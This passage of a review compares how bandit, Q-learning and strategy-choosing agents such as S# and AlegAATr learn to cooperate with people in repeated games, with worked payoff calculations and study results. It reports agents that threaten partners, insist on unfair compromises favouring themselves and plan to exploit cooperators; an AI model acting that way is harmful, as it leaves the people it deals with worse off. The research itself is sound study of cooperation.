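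In Neto and colleagues' simulations, UCB1's cooperation declined more gradually than epsilon-greedy's as p fell, and held up better when p was low and q high. But it could collapse as q approached zero. Neto and colleagues explain that UCB1's exploration bonus was large enough to make a cooperating robot try defecting, but too small to make a defecting robot try cooperating, which required overcoming a larger payoff difference.

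Among Trust Cooperators, UCB1 can stop cooperating almost entirely, playing only about 15 times in 2,000 rounds. Suppose the robot plays in round 1 and receives 5, then keeps in round 2 and receives 3. In round 3 it plays again, but the child has seen it keep and does the same, so the robot receives nothing. Its average for playing is now 2.5, and it keeps in rounds 4 and 5. By round 6 the bonus for playing has grown enough for the robot to try again, but the child copies its last keep and it again receives nothing. The same happens at the next trial, in round 12. Each failure lowers the average for playing and lengthens the wait before the next trial, so the robot never plays twice in a row and never learns that these children would reward it for doing so.

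A forgiving child, one who played in round 6 despite having seen the robot keep, would have broken the pattern. The total for playing would have risen to 6.4, against 6.1 for keeping, so the robot would have played again in round 7, this time with a child who had just seen it play. The 36 per cent of children who trusted a robot they had seen defect may therefore have allowed UCB1 to learn cooperation at the measured rates.

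Thompson sampling depended on both rates about equally. It could sustain modest cooperation with a low p and a high q, or the reverse, but its region of very high cooperation was the smallest of the three. Neto and colleagues describe this symmetry without deriving it, but the comparison with a coin-tossing robot offers a rough explanation. Such a robot meets as many children who have seen it play as children who have seen it keep, so playing earns more than keeping on average if

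(p + q)/2 × (b + 3) > 3, or p + q > 6 / (b + 3)

This condition gives p and q equal weight. At b = 2, p + q has to exceed 1.2, but the children's rates add up to 1.17, so b would have to exceed about 2.13 for the condition to hold with these children. In the simulations, Thompson sampling needed a substantially higher b than the other two learning rules before its cooperation became stable, but it then cooperated as much as they did.

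A related condition holds when both players are learning. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed pairs of identical Q-learners in a stag hunt. When exploration is rare, these learners switch from defection to cooperation more often than the reverse if R + S > T + P. With the brick payoffs, this means b + 3 > 6, or b > 3. The experiment set b at 2, so two such robots paired together would tend to spend more time keeping than playing.

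### The four corners

The corners of the square of possible p and q values show what each algorithm is sensitive to. With Always Trust children (1, 1) there is no trap, because the robot's past behavior makes no difference and every attempt at playing brings 5 bricks. With Never Trust children (0, 0) every attempt brings nothing, so a robot that stops cooperating has learned correctly. No algorithm could earn more than 3 bricks a round there, and the children also keep their 3.

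At the Trust Cooperators corner (1, 0), a robot that stops is making a mistake, because steady playing would give it and each child 5 bricks a round instead of 3. Epsilon-greedy can find this outcome, UCB1 can miss it, and Thompson sampling cooperates less than it does with forgiving children. In human experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people's strategies lie mostly along the edge that ends in this corner. If people responded to a robot in the same way, UCB1's weakness here would matter more in practice than its resilience elsewhere.

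The Trust Defectors corner (0, 1) is the least realistic, but the algorithms differ most clearly there. Steady playing earns nothing and steady keeping earns 3, while a robot that alternates averages 4 by earning 3 and 5 in turn. Epsilon-greedy mostly keeps. Thompson sampling can go on cooperating at a modest level, and the coin-toss reasoning suggests why. If the robot plays at random in a share x of rounds, playing earns 5(1 − x) on average. This equals the 3 bricks from keeping when x is 0.4, so the robot drifts towards playing two times in five, which earns no more than always keeping. Only a robot that remembered its last move could reliably alternate, so a high cooperation index at this corner does not show that the robot has learned successfully.

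### Settings and run length

Neto and colleagues tuned epsilon-greedy's ε and UCB1's c at b = 2 and then left them fixed to see what happens when someone tunes an algorithm on data from one place and deploys it in another. The simulations are therefore a good test of one fixed robot among different groups of people, but they do not show the best each algorithm could do. UCB1's collapse among unforgiving children depends partly on its large exploration bonus, which Neto and colleagues chose for a setting where a third of children forgave.

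The same value of c has a different effect when b changes, because UCB1 adds its bonus to an average measured in bricks. If a successful game yields 11 bricks instead of 5 and c stays the same, the bonus is smaller relative to the rewards and the algorithm explores less. A designer who reused c in a game with higher rewards would therefore change the robot's behaviour, even if the code stayed the same.

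The length of a trial also affects cooperation. All three algorithms generally cooperated more as they learned, but with some groups of people they cooperated less. When Neto and colleagues increased the number of rounds, a large region of cooperation shrank only for epsilon-greedy. They explain that this algorithm starts optimistically and then optimises its payoff. Its early cooperation with people below the threshold is therefore a mistake that it later corrects.

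A pilot study could easily miss this. Suppose a robot starts out playing, in a group of children with a p of 0.5, and tries keeping only when a random choice makes it do so. Playing earns 2.5 bricks a round and keeping earns 3, but the robot cannot learn this until it has tried keeping. With ε at 1/128, the chance that it never tries keeping in a 100-round pilot is (255/256)^100, or about 68 per cent, and it would then look like a reliable cooperator throughout. After 2,000 rounds, almost all such robots would have tried keeping, and most would have learned to prefer it.

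Geng and colleagues found similar false cooperation between two Q-learners. In their game, each player can accept a cost to give the other a larger benefit, so defecting always earns more in a single round. Learners that start with optimistic enough estimates can still settle into cooperating more than half the time if their exploration rate is below 1 − √(cost/benefit). If the benefit is four times the cost, the limit is 0.5. Above the limit, this cooperation disappears. Geng and colleagues call the state a pseudo-equilibrium because it lasts only while the learners explore too little to correct their estimates.

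Low exploration therefore protects a cooperating robot from damaging its own reputation on the side of the threshold where cooperation is worthwhile, but on the other side it only delays the robot's discovery that cooperation is not worthwhile. An observer who sees only that the robot is cooperating cannot tell which is happening.

### No algorithm is best everywhere

Neto and colleagues conclude that none of the three algorithms is best in all circumstances. Epsilon-greedy does best with people who reward cooperation and never forgive a defection. UCB1 does better when p is somewhat too low but many people forgive. Thompson sampling maintains some cooperation with people who reward only defection. When b is high enough, all three cooperate with children like those at the school.

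The ranking also changes with the game and the partner. *The Illusion of Collusion* studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which deterministic bandits, such as UCB, always learn to cooperate with each other. Two epsilon-greedy learners never learn to cooperate in the long run if their exploration rate is constant, but sometimes do if it fades over time. Epsilon-greedy was slightly ahead of UCB1 among the children, but it comes last here. Random exploration breaks up the parallel moves that make cooperation look profitable to both learners, and each then discovers that defecting gives a higher payoff.

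*Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2020) also shows bandits behaving differently with different partners. It reports a tournament between fixed strategies, bandits and more complex learners, with games of 50 or 60 rounds. The bandits learned to cooperate with a partner who always cooperated, but across all two-player games they defected more than any other class of learner. However, the paper lists 5 points for mutual cooperation and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, which would make the game a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Unless that is a misprint, cooperating was the best reply to a partner who always cooperated.

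These results limit when simple learning rules are useful, because whoever chooses the algorithm and its settings needs rough estimates of p, q and b. When the designer sets the rewards, b is the easiest to find out. The designer can estimate p by letting the robot cooperate and counting how many people cooperate in return. Estimating q is harder on the people involved, because the robot first has to defect against them.

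## The case for memory and foresight

A bandit algorithm can get stuck in defection in the brick game because it ignores the effect of the robot's choice today on how the next child treats it. Those who think learners need memory and foresight would give the robot a record of its last move, so that it can distinguish playing after it last played from playing after it last kept. They would also have it give enough weight to later rewards to accept a loss now for better treatment later. In theory, this works in the brick game, but algorithms with both memory and foresight still cooperate much less with each other than people do.

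### The Q-learning update

Q-learning provides both memory and foresight. After each round, the learner updates Q(s, a), its estimate of the long-run value of the action a that it has just taken in situation s:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q(s′))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, best Q(s′) is the value of the better action in s′, and γ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far a single round moves the estimate.

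Suppose the robot in the brick game remembers only its own last move. It has two situations, "I played" and "I kept", and four values to learn. Let α be 0.15 and γ be 0.9. With the children at the school, a robot that always plays earns 4.05 bricks a round on average, which has a discounted total of 4.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 40.5. Suppose the robot has learned this value, has just kept its bricks, and values playing from there at 36. It plays, the child keeps, and it gets nothing. The update is

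0.85 × 36 + 0.15 × (0 + 0.9 × 40.5) = 36.07

The estimate rises slightly even though the robot has just lost three bricks, because the next child has seen the robot play and will probably play too. A bandit algorithm would have lowered its average reward for playing.

### What memory adds

A robot that remembers its last move can always play, always keep, or alternate between the two. When it alternates, every child it plays with has just seen it keep, so it earns q(b + 3) bricks in one round and 3 in the next. The table gives its average bricks per round when b = 2.

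| Children | p, q | Always play | Always keep | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the school | 0.81, 0.36 | 4.05 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Always Trust | 1, 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Never Trust | 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Trust Cooperators | 1, 0 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Trust Defectors | 0, 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Alternating is best only with Trust Defectors, where the children also average 4. Memory alone is enough to find this pattern, because the immediate reward is higher for playing after keeping (5 bricks rather than 3) and for keeping after playing (3 rather than nothing).

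Neto and colleagues assume that each child responds only to the robot's last move, so the robot needs to remember only that move. In other settings, this would not be enough. Zheng and colleagues criticise many early studies for giving learners no information except their own last action. A robot that meets the same child again would also need to remember what the child did.

### How much foresight the robot needs

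A robot that has been keeping its bricks can continue to do so, for a discounted total of 3 / (1 − γ). If it switches to playing for good, it earns q(b + 3) in the first round and p(b + 3) in every later one. Switching is better if

γ > (3 − q(b + 3)) / ((p − q)(b + 3))

The numerator is how much less the robot earns in the first round by playing than by keeping. The denominator is how much more it earns from playing when the child has seen it play rather than keep. At the school, the threshold is (3 − 1.8) / (0.45 × 5), or about 0.53. A robot with a lower discount factor would keep repeating its last choice even if it knew the children's response rates exactly, so memory without foresight would not get it out of the trap.

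The threshold is 0.6 with Trust Cooperators. With the children at the school, it is 0.31 when b is 3, 0.87 when b is 1, and 0.95 when b is 0.8. It reaches 1 exactly where steady cooperation stops being worthwhile. So in principle, a sufficiently far-sighted learner can escape the trap whenever cooperation is worthwhile, even at the low values of b where all three bandits stopped cooperating.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes a similar point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a policy with no memory can sustain only the single-round outcome, defection, but one bit of memory can sustain cooperation. In its example, the threshold discount factor is 0.5, so an experimenter who finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured the threshold, not a property of the algorithm. The same two discount factors would also fall on either side of the brick game's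 0.53.

A robot also has to learn the values used in this calculation. If it has settled on keeping in both situations, it must play twice in a row by chance before it gets any evidence about steady playing. With epsilon-greedy's exploration rate of 1/128, this happens about once in 65,536 rounds, more than thirty times the length of Neto and colleagues' simulations. High starting estimates would help by making the robot try playing early. Once it has learned what a good reputation is worth, it is unlikely to get stuck on keeping. At γ = 0.9, keeping forever is worth 30 and returning to playing is worth 38.25. The robot's estimate for keeping therefore falls as it keeps, and it soon tries playing again.

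Foresight also helps less if few people know how the robot has behaved. Geng and colleagues extended their game of costly help to players who sometimes know each other's reputation. Helping only those with a good reputation is a stable strategy if the discount factor, multiplied by the chance that a player knows the other's reputation, exceeds the cost of helping divided by its benefit to the other player. If the benefit is four times the cost and players always know each other's reputation, a discount factor above 0.25 is enough. If they know it half the time, the discount factor has to exceed 0.5, and if they know it less than a quarter of the time, no discount factor is high enough.

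### Fixed partners and learning partners

The children in the simulated chain never change their response rates, which makes them easy to learn from. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had Q-learners play against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy, and against other Q-learners. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had more difficulty with each other because each was adapting to a partner that was also changing. Those with longer histories, lookup tables instead of neural networks, and longer exploration did best. Barto (1996), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*, the final report of the project that included this work, concluded that such games required more sophisticated algorithms.

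Whether steady cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat depends on the payoffs and the discount factor. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs that Kasberger and colleagues use and a reward of 40 for mutual cooperation, it is the best reply if the discount factor is above 0.4. With a reward of 32, the discount factor has to be above 0.9, because a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 31 per round and gets 50 in the first round.

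When cooperation is beneficial, a few partners who reciprocate can be enough for an agent to learn it. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) reports simulations in which some players always used tit-for-tat and the rest were Q-learners. Q-learners with no tit-for-tat neighbours preferred to defect in every situation. They began to cooperate when they had one such neighbour, and became more inclined to cooperate as the number rose. This is encouraging for robots among people, since many people play tit-for-tat.

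Foresight also matters in groups made up only of learners. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), which simulates Q-learners on a grid, cooperation was negligible at discount factors of 0.7 or below, however many neighbours each learner had. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) adds reputations and finds that cooperation emerges only with a high discount factor and a low learning rate, because fast learning overwrites past experience. On the grid, however, a higher learning rate helped when learners had many neighbours, because they met each situation too rarely to learn about it slowly. A robot that remembers more about people would face the same problem, because it would have more situations to learn about from the same number of meetings.

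### People and algorithms in the same games

Kasberger and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether memory and foresight are enough. They compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, combining three rewards for mutual cooperation with four discount factors. For people, the discount factor was the chance that the game would continue for another round. The researchers ran four versions with 240 participants and took the human results for the other eight from earlier experiments.

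The table gives the percentage of rounds in which players cooperated. The algorithms use their standard settings, with a memory of one round and a learning rate of 0.15.

| Discount factor | Reward 32: people / algorithms | Reward 40: people / algorithms | Reward 48: people / algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 45 / 3 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 0 | 60 / 0.35 | 68 / 31 |
| 0.90 | 36 / 9 | 80 / 39 | 89 / 66 |
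| 0.95 | 52 / 38 | 83 / 55 | 88 / 60 |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and significantly more in eight. The algorithms cooperated more when they had more foresight. With a reward of 40, their cooperation rose from zero to 55 per cent as the discount factor increased. But they needed much more foresight to cooperate than the theory requires.

The version with a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75 is the clearest example. With that reward, two grim trigger players can sustain cooperation at any discount factor of 0.40 or more. At 0.75, a player choosing between grim trigger and always defecting should choose grim trigger if they think the other player is at least 27 per cent likely to do the same. People cooperated about 60 per cent of the time, while the algorithms almost never did. The algorithms had the memory and foresight to sustain cooperation,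 but this was not enough for them to learn it from scratch with a partner doing the same.

More exploration helped the algorithms cooperate only where cooperation was already easiest. Kasberger and colleagues raised the expected number of times an algorithm would try each action in each situation by chance from 20 to 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.95, the algorithms then cooperated slightly more than people with rewards of 40 (85 against 83 per cent) and 48 (91 against 88 per cent). In harder versions, more exploration reduced cooperation, for example from 38 to 8 per cent at the same discount factor with a reward of 32.

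Longer memory did not consistently increase cooperation either. At the standard level of exploration, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 40, cooperation fell from 55 per cent with one round of memory to 45 with two and 41 with three. At the higher level of exploration, two rounds of memory raised cooperation to about 97 per cent. Across all the simulations, memory affected cooperation far less than the reward and the discount factor did. Sandholm and Crites's advice to use longer histories and more exploration therefore holds for the easiest games but not for the others.

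Kasberger and colleagues point out that people have learned to cooperate throughout their lives and can interpret each other's intentions, whereas the algorithms start from nothing. The gap between people and Q-learners therefore reflects these advantages as well as how badly Q-learners learn.

### What the algorithms learned to do

The algorithms played tit-for-tat less often than people did and almost never learned grim trigger, the other main strategy among cooperative people. They relied more on win-stay-lose-shift and on a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift.

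A win-shift-lose-shift player cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in half of all rounds. With a reward of 48, this was the most common strategy at the two highest discount factors, used by 56 and 64 per cent of the algorithms. Its spread explains why the algorithms' cooperation fell from 66 to 60 per cent when the discount factor rose from 0.90 to 0.95.

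Kasberger and colleagues explain how the strategy can develop:

1. Both algorithms start out defecting in every situation and earn 25 a round.
2. The value of defecting after mutual defection gradually falls below the initial estimate for cooperating there, so each algorithm eventually tries cooperating.
3. If both switch at about the same time, they earn 48, which reinforces cooperation after mutual defection.
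4. Neither has learned to cooperate after mutual cooperation, so both defect in the next round and the cycle repeats.

Either player could do better by defecting when the other cooperates. It would earn 50 instead of 48 and return to the same position two rounds later. The algorithms can fail to learn this because their estimate of what follows such a defection may date from when both always defected. When Kasberger and colleagues kept exploration at 5 per cent or more, the strategy became less common but did not disappear.

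A robot that has to adapt to new people also needs to keep exploring. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs of Q-learners that never stop exploring. Because these learners keep switching strategies, the researchers measured the share of time each pair spent cooperating. They derived a discount factor above which win-stay-lose-shift should be more stable than always defecting, and this threshold predicted well whether cooperation or defection dominated in their simulations. The threshold rises with the exploration rate and falls as the reward for cooperation increases. Grim trigger was practically absent in this study too.

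With Kasberger and colleagues' payoffs and 5 per cent exploration, the formula gives a threshold discount factor of about 0.74 for a reward of 48, and no discount factor is high enough for rewards of 40 or 32. This roughly matches their results when exploration stayed at that level. With a reward of 48, the algorithms cooperated in 16 per cent of rounds at a discount factor of 0.75 and in 84 per cent at 0.90. With a reward of 32, they hardly cooperated. The exception is a reward of 40 with a discount factor of 0.95, where they cooperated in 74 per cent of rounds. However, Meylahn and Schäfer did not test discount factors above 0.85.

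The strategies also depend on whether partners change. In the main simulations, each algorithm played one endless game with the same partner. Starting new games with that partner made little difference. When the researchers put algorithms in groups of ten and changed partners after each game, as in the human experiments, cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except at a discount factor of 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Training also took longer in these groups, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a robot in a school or workplace would also change partners, so the low figures may be more relevant.

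### Why these habits may misfire with people

Kasberger and colleagues did not pair an algorithm with a person, and leave this to future work. Anwar and Georgalos had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a machine, but it was a chatbot built on GPT-5.2, not a Q-learner. The strategies give some idea of what might happen if a person played a Q-learner. The table shows the long-run average payoffs per round when an agent that has stopped learning meets different partners, with a reward of 48 for mutual cooperation. The win-stay-lose-shift agent has defected once by accident.

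| Agent's strategy | With its own copy: agent / partner | With tit-for-tat: agent / partner | With grim trigger: agent / partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-shift-lose-shift | 36.5 / 36.5 | 29 / 29 | 18.5 / 37.5 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift, after one accident | 48 / 48 | 29 / 29 | 18.5 / 37.5 |

A win-stay-lose-shift agent can repair a mistake only if its partner returns to cooperation at the same time, and people who play tit-for-tat or grim trigger do not. With a tit-for-tat player, a mistake starts a three-round cycle in which the agent defects while the person cooperates, then both defect, and then the agent cooperates while the person defects. Mutual cooperation returns only if one of them makes another mistake. With a grim trigger player, the agent cooperates every second round, but the person defects every time.

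An agent that went on learning could correct these habits, as Sandholm and Crites's learners did against tit-for-tat, but it might take too long to help the person it was playing with. The longest games in Kasberger and colleagues' comparison lasted 20 rounds on average, a tiny fraction of the algorithms' training. Continued learning also requires continued exploration, and a single exploratory defection would end cooperation with a grim trigger partner. An agent that picks at random in 5 per cent of rounds, and so defects by chance in 2.5 per cent, has about a 40 per cent chance of defecting at least once in 20 rounds.

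## The case for ready-made strategies and speech

Q-learners may learn too slowly to help the people they play with. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) argue that an agent has only a few rounds to establish cooperation with a person, so they give it complete strategies and let it learn which one to use. A learner that chooses single actions has to piece together something like tit-for-tat by trial and error, while one that chooses among strategies only has to find out whether tit-for-tat works with this partner. Crandall and colleagues also want the agent to state its intentions, because people rely on talk to establish cooperation with each other.

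### How S# works

Their algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), plays repeated games with a single partner. It needs a description of the game in advance, including both players' payoffs, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes a set of strategies from the game.
2. It estimates each strategy's potential, the highest average payoff it could bring. It keeps those whose potential is at least equal to its aspiration level, the payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable.
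3. If the partner has proposed a plan, it narrows the list to strategies that fit the plan. If none fit, it goes back to the full list from step 2.
4. It chooses a strategy from the list by a "good enough" rule, which favours staying with one that meets the aspiration level.
5. It follows that strategy for several rounds and sends messages that match it.
6. It moves the aspiration level towards the average payoff it has just received, and returns to step 2.

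The version that played with people had 13 strategies. Five offered the partner a compromise and punished any departure from it, and five followed the same compromises without punishing. The other three included a simple learning algorithm and a cautious strategy that secured the highest payoff it could guarantee.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 50, 40, 25 and 12, illustrates the compromises. If both players always cooperate, each earns 40. If the partner always cooperates while the agent defects every second round, the agent averages 45 and the partner 26. This compromise is unfair, but the agent can try to insist on it because the partner still earns slightly more than the 25 from mutual defection.

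The agent punishes a partner who defects until the partner has earned less than they would have by keeping to the compromise. A partner who breaks off mutual cooperation earns 50 instead of 40. If the agent defects in the next round, the partner gets at most 25, for a total of at most 75 over the two rounds instead of 80. One round of punishment is therefore enough, and the agent can return to cooperation, which a grim trigger player would never do.

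The aspiration level changes according to

new aspiration = λ^m × old aspiration + (1 − λ^m) × R

where m is the number of rounds the agent has just followed its strategy, R is its average payoff in those rounds, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that λ^m is 0.8 and the aspiration level starts at 45. Mutual cooperation is worth only 40, so the agent does not consider it and insists on the unfair compromise. The partner refuses, both defect, and the agent earns 25 a round. Its aspiration falls to 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 25 = 41, and after another such period to 37.8. Mutual cooperation now qualifies. If the partner has proposed it, step 3 removes the unfair compromise from the list and the agent cooperates. As long as this brings 40 a round, the aspiration level rises towards 40 without passing it, so the agent has no reason to try anything else.

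Each of S#'s strategies has a table that links game events to messages. When S# uses a strategy that punishes, it first announces what it expects and what will happen if the partner does not comply. Later it praises the partner or complains, announces a punishment, and says when it has forgiven them. The messages come from a menu of 19 phrases, and MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker* gives "Do as I say, or I'll punish you" and "Give me another chance" as examples. S# stops sending messages if the partner keeps ignoring its proposals, and listens less to a partner who does not carry out their own proposals. When neither player can send messages, S# is identical to an older algorithm called S++.

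### Why not choose strategies epsilon-greedily?

The EEE algorithm applies the epsilon-greedy rule to whole strategies instead of single actions. In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) gave EEE the same strategies as S# and the same ability to send and understand messages. Their version, EEE#, followed each strategy it chose for three rounds. Its chance of choosing at random fell from 30 per cent at the start to 5 per cent after 50 rounds.

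EEE is easier to exploit than S# because it compares strategies only with each other, while S# compares them with an aspiration level. EEE values a strategy it has never tried at the payoff it can guarantee itself, which is 25 in the prisoner's dilemma above. If the partner secures the better side of the unfair compromise, the agent gets 26. EEE rates this above any untried strategy, so it will accept the compromise until a random choice leads to something better. An S# agent with an aspiration level near 40 would reject it.

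Oudah and colleagues found this difference in play with people. Ninety-six volunteers in Abu Dhabi each played four games of 50 rounds, half of them with S# and half with EEE#. S# retaliated immediately after 76 per cent of the rounds in which its partner exploited it, and EEE# after 27 per cent. S# earned more than EEE#, but people earned more with EEE#, so an owner who chose S# to maximise the agent's earnings would leave the people it meets worse off. Even so, Oudah and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people wanted to play with the two algorithms again.

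### Tests with algorithms and with people

Crandall and colleagues first compared 25 algorithms across the 144 types of game that two players with two choices each can face. They ranked the algorithms by six measures, including average payoff and worst result with any partner, in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The table shows how some of them ranked across all measures and game lengths.

| Algorithm | Mean rank | Best and worst rank |
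|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1 and 2 |
| EEE | 9.1 | 2 and 14 |
| Q-learning | 14.4 | 4 and 20 |
| A generous form of tit-for-tat | 15.3 | 8 and 23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 17.6 | 9 and 25 |

Q-learning ranked 17th by average payoff in games of 100 and 1,000 rounds, but 7th in games of 50,000. This supports the argument that it learns too slowly for people. Generous tit-for-tat fell from 11th in the shortest games to 22nd in the longest because it does not adapt to its partner. It does well in prisoner's dilemmas, but many of the 144 games reward other behaviour.

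S++ did not repeat its success with algorithms when it played with people. In four games, both players cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with each other in these games either, so the difficulty was not specific to the machine. Crandall and colleagues then added speech. In all, they ran three studies with 220 participants and 472 games.

In the final study, 66 people played a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and in the Alternator Game, they do best by taking turns at the higher payoff. The interface did not reveal whether the partner was a person or S#. Without messages, players seldom cooperated, whether they were two people or a person and S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair. Pairs of S# agents cooperated more than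 either kind, and even without messages they did as well as pairs that included a person and could exchange messages.

S# sent significantly more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise. Participants still rated it about as intelligent as human partners and its intentions about as clear, and many could not tell that it was a machine.

### Loyalty, promises and plans

Crandall and colleagues attribute much of S#'s success to its loyalty and to keeping its promises. After two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, S# rarely defected. Many people did, which almost always reduced their earnings. Many also broke their promises, whereas S# usually did what it proposed because its messages described the strategy it was already following. The researchers estimate that two people would have cooperated nearly as much as two S# agents if they had been equally loyal and honest.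 This estimate assumes that the rest of their play would have stayed the same, although people might well act differently with a partner they could rely on.

Oudah and colleagues tested which parts of the agent's speech mattered by giving the algorithms four styles: polite and encouraging, factual, insulting, and silent. Silent agents could still take their partners' proposals into account, but people cooperated less with them than with agents that spoke, including the insulting ones. However, people thought poorly of S# when it was insulting or silent, and were less keen to play with it again.

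In a second study with 48 people in Utah, the researchers removed the agent's ability to propose plans and to understand its partner's. Polite remarks alone then had no detectable advantage over silence on any measure. Speech therefore seems to have helped mainly by letting the players agree on a plan, and politeness made the agent better liked.

### Few games, fixed phrases and a hidden partner

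Crandall and colleagues tested S# with people in only five games, all with two players who knew each other's payoffs and past moves. S# also depends on meeting the same partner repeatedly. In the brick game, the robot meets a new child every round, so a child who keeps their bricks has left before the robot can punish or forgive them. The robot would have to rely on its reputation with onlookers instead, and S# does not model onlookers.

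The fixed phrases made communication easier because the agent could match each proposal to a strategy. Ordinary conversation is vaguer, and Anwar and Georgalos have since studied it by letting people chat with a language model. Hiding the partner's identity is a larger limitation for robots, because people can see that a robot is a machine.

### S# on a physical robot

In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) put S# on a robot arm with a screen for a face. The robot played 15 rounds of the Block Dilemma with each of 45 people. In this game, two players take turns choosing from nine blocks until each has three, and they lose money if their blocks do not form a valid set. They can split the blocks fairly every round, or alternate who collects the most valuable set. In the version described in a preprint, *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall,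 Oudah and colleagues, 2017), the fair split gives each player 18 points. The best set is worth 40 and leaves the other player with 10, so alternating averages 25. Alternating is also riskier, because the player who gives way first has to trust the other to do the same in the next round.

Whiting and colleagues first watched people play each other. None of the ten pairs who could not communicate took turns, and most settled on the fair split. Pairs who could talk often took turns from the first round. Pairs of S# agents often learned to take turns without talking and almost never settled on the fair split.

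With a robot that gave no signals, people cooperated in only about 25 per cent of rounds, partly because S#'s aspiration level is at first too high for it to consider the fair split. The robot instead tries to take turns or to get the best set every time, while a cautious person looks for the safe option. Both players lost money in many rounds. When the robot stated its plans, people's average earnings rose from 46 to 76 cents a round and the robot's from 76 cents to $1.04.

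Facial expressions and remarks about the robot's feelings also increased cooperation, even when it did not state its plans. This seems to conflict with the finding that polite remarks alone were no better than silence. One difference is that Whiting and colleagues' robot could always understand people's proposals, whereas Oudah and colleagues' agent without plans could not. Each group also had only about a dozen people.

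To find out whether people were reacting to the robot's appearance or its strategy, the researchers had ten more people play silently against a person who secretly followed instructions from S#. The results resembled those with the silent robot, and these pairs fought significantly more than ordinary human pairs. This suggests that people were reacting mainly to the strategy, though a group of ten is too small to rule out an effect of appearance.

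The robot also tended to cooperate on terms that favored itself. In 12 of the 22 games in which it could state its plans, it proposed always getting the best set, while people proposed the same for themselves in only four. Across all conditions, the robot earned 90 cents a round and people 61. Whiting and colleagues conclude that such agents should consider risk and fairness as well as payoff.

### Predicting when a strategy will work

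S# discovers that a strategy does not suit its partner only after the strategy has paid badly. AlegAATr (pronounced "alligator"), which Pedersen and Crandall introduced in *AlegAATr the Bandit* (2023), tries to predict this by checking the assumptions behind each strategy. For example, cooperating and punishing defection makes sense only if the partner is willing to cooperate and will respond to punishment. Small programs score each assumption between 0 and 1 as the game goes on. A model trained on earlier games then converts the scores into a correction:

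predicted payoff = payoff the strategy should bring × correction

If a strategy should bring 60 points a round but brought only half as much in earlier games with similar scores, the prediction is 30 points. In the basic version, the agent follows whichever strategy has the highest prediction.

Pedersen and Crandall show how this works in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation yields 60 and mutual defection yields 20. Two AlegAATr agents started by cooperating. After a few rounds, each predicted that it could exploit the other without retaliation, so it defected. When the other retaliated, the predictions changed and both went back to cooperating. With a partner who always defected, the agent mostly defected but occasionally offered to cooperate. When that partner changed strategy in round 11, the agent immediately predicted higher payoffs from cooperating. An agent that relied on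 average past payoffs would have taken longer to adjust after ten rounds of low payoffs.

In three 20-round games between algorithms, AlegAATr earned significantly more than S++, EEE and a learner that estimated which strategy its partner was using. Its advantage with people was less clear. Thirty-three participants each played eight 20-round games of the Block Dilemma, two with each algorithm. AlegAATr earned significantly more than EEE, but not more than S++ or the other learner.

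To vary the strategies people used, Pedersen and Crandall suggested to ten participants that they might benefit from bullying their partner, suggested to another ten that they might benefit from cooperating, and gave the remaining 13 no advice. AlegAATr outscored EEE by around 5 points on a normalised scale in all three groups, though the difference was not statistically significant in the group encouraged to bully. This is some evidence that AlegAATr's advantage does not depend on having cooperative partners, but the study measured only the agent's earnings, not how well its partners did.

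The method can also help a robot decide when to ask for help. In a simulated task, a robot had to arrange blocks on a table, either by itself or by asking a bystander. AlegAATr asked first and started the work itself after about 35 seconds without a response. With a fully responsive simulated bystander, it finished significantly faster than 12 people who chose the robot's actions, because most of them preferred to have the robot do the work.

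### Learning to choose with a neural network

Pedersen and Crandall's *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (2026) replaces AlegAATr's prediction model with a deep neural network trained by Q-learning. The network still chooses among ready-made strategies, but it is fully trained before it plays with the test partners.

The paper also introduces an adaptability score, which is the lower of two scores. The competitive score measures how close an agent comes to the best possible payoff when its partners will not cooperate. The cooperative score compares the payoff the agent gets when playing with cooperative partners to the payoff from full cooperation. Both are normally between 0 and 1, though an agent that exploits cooperators can exceed 1 on the cooperative score.

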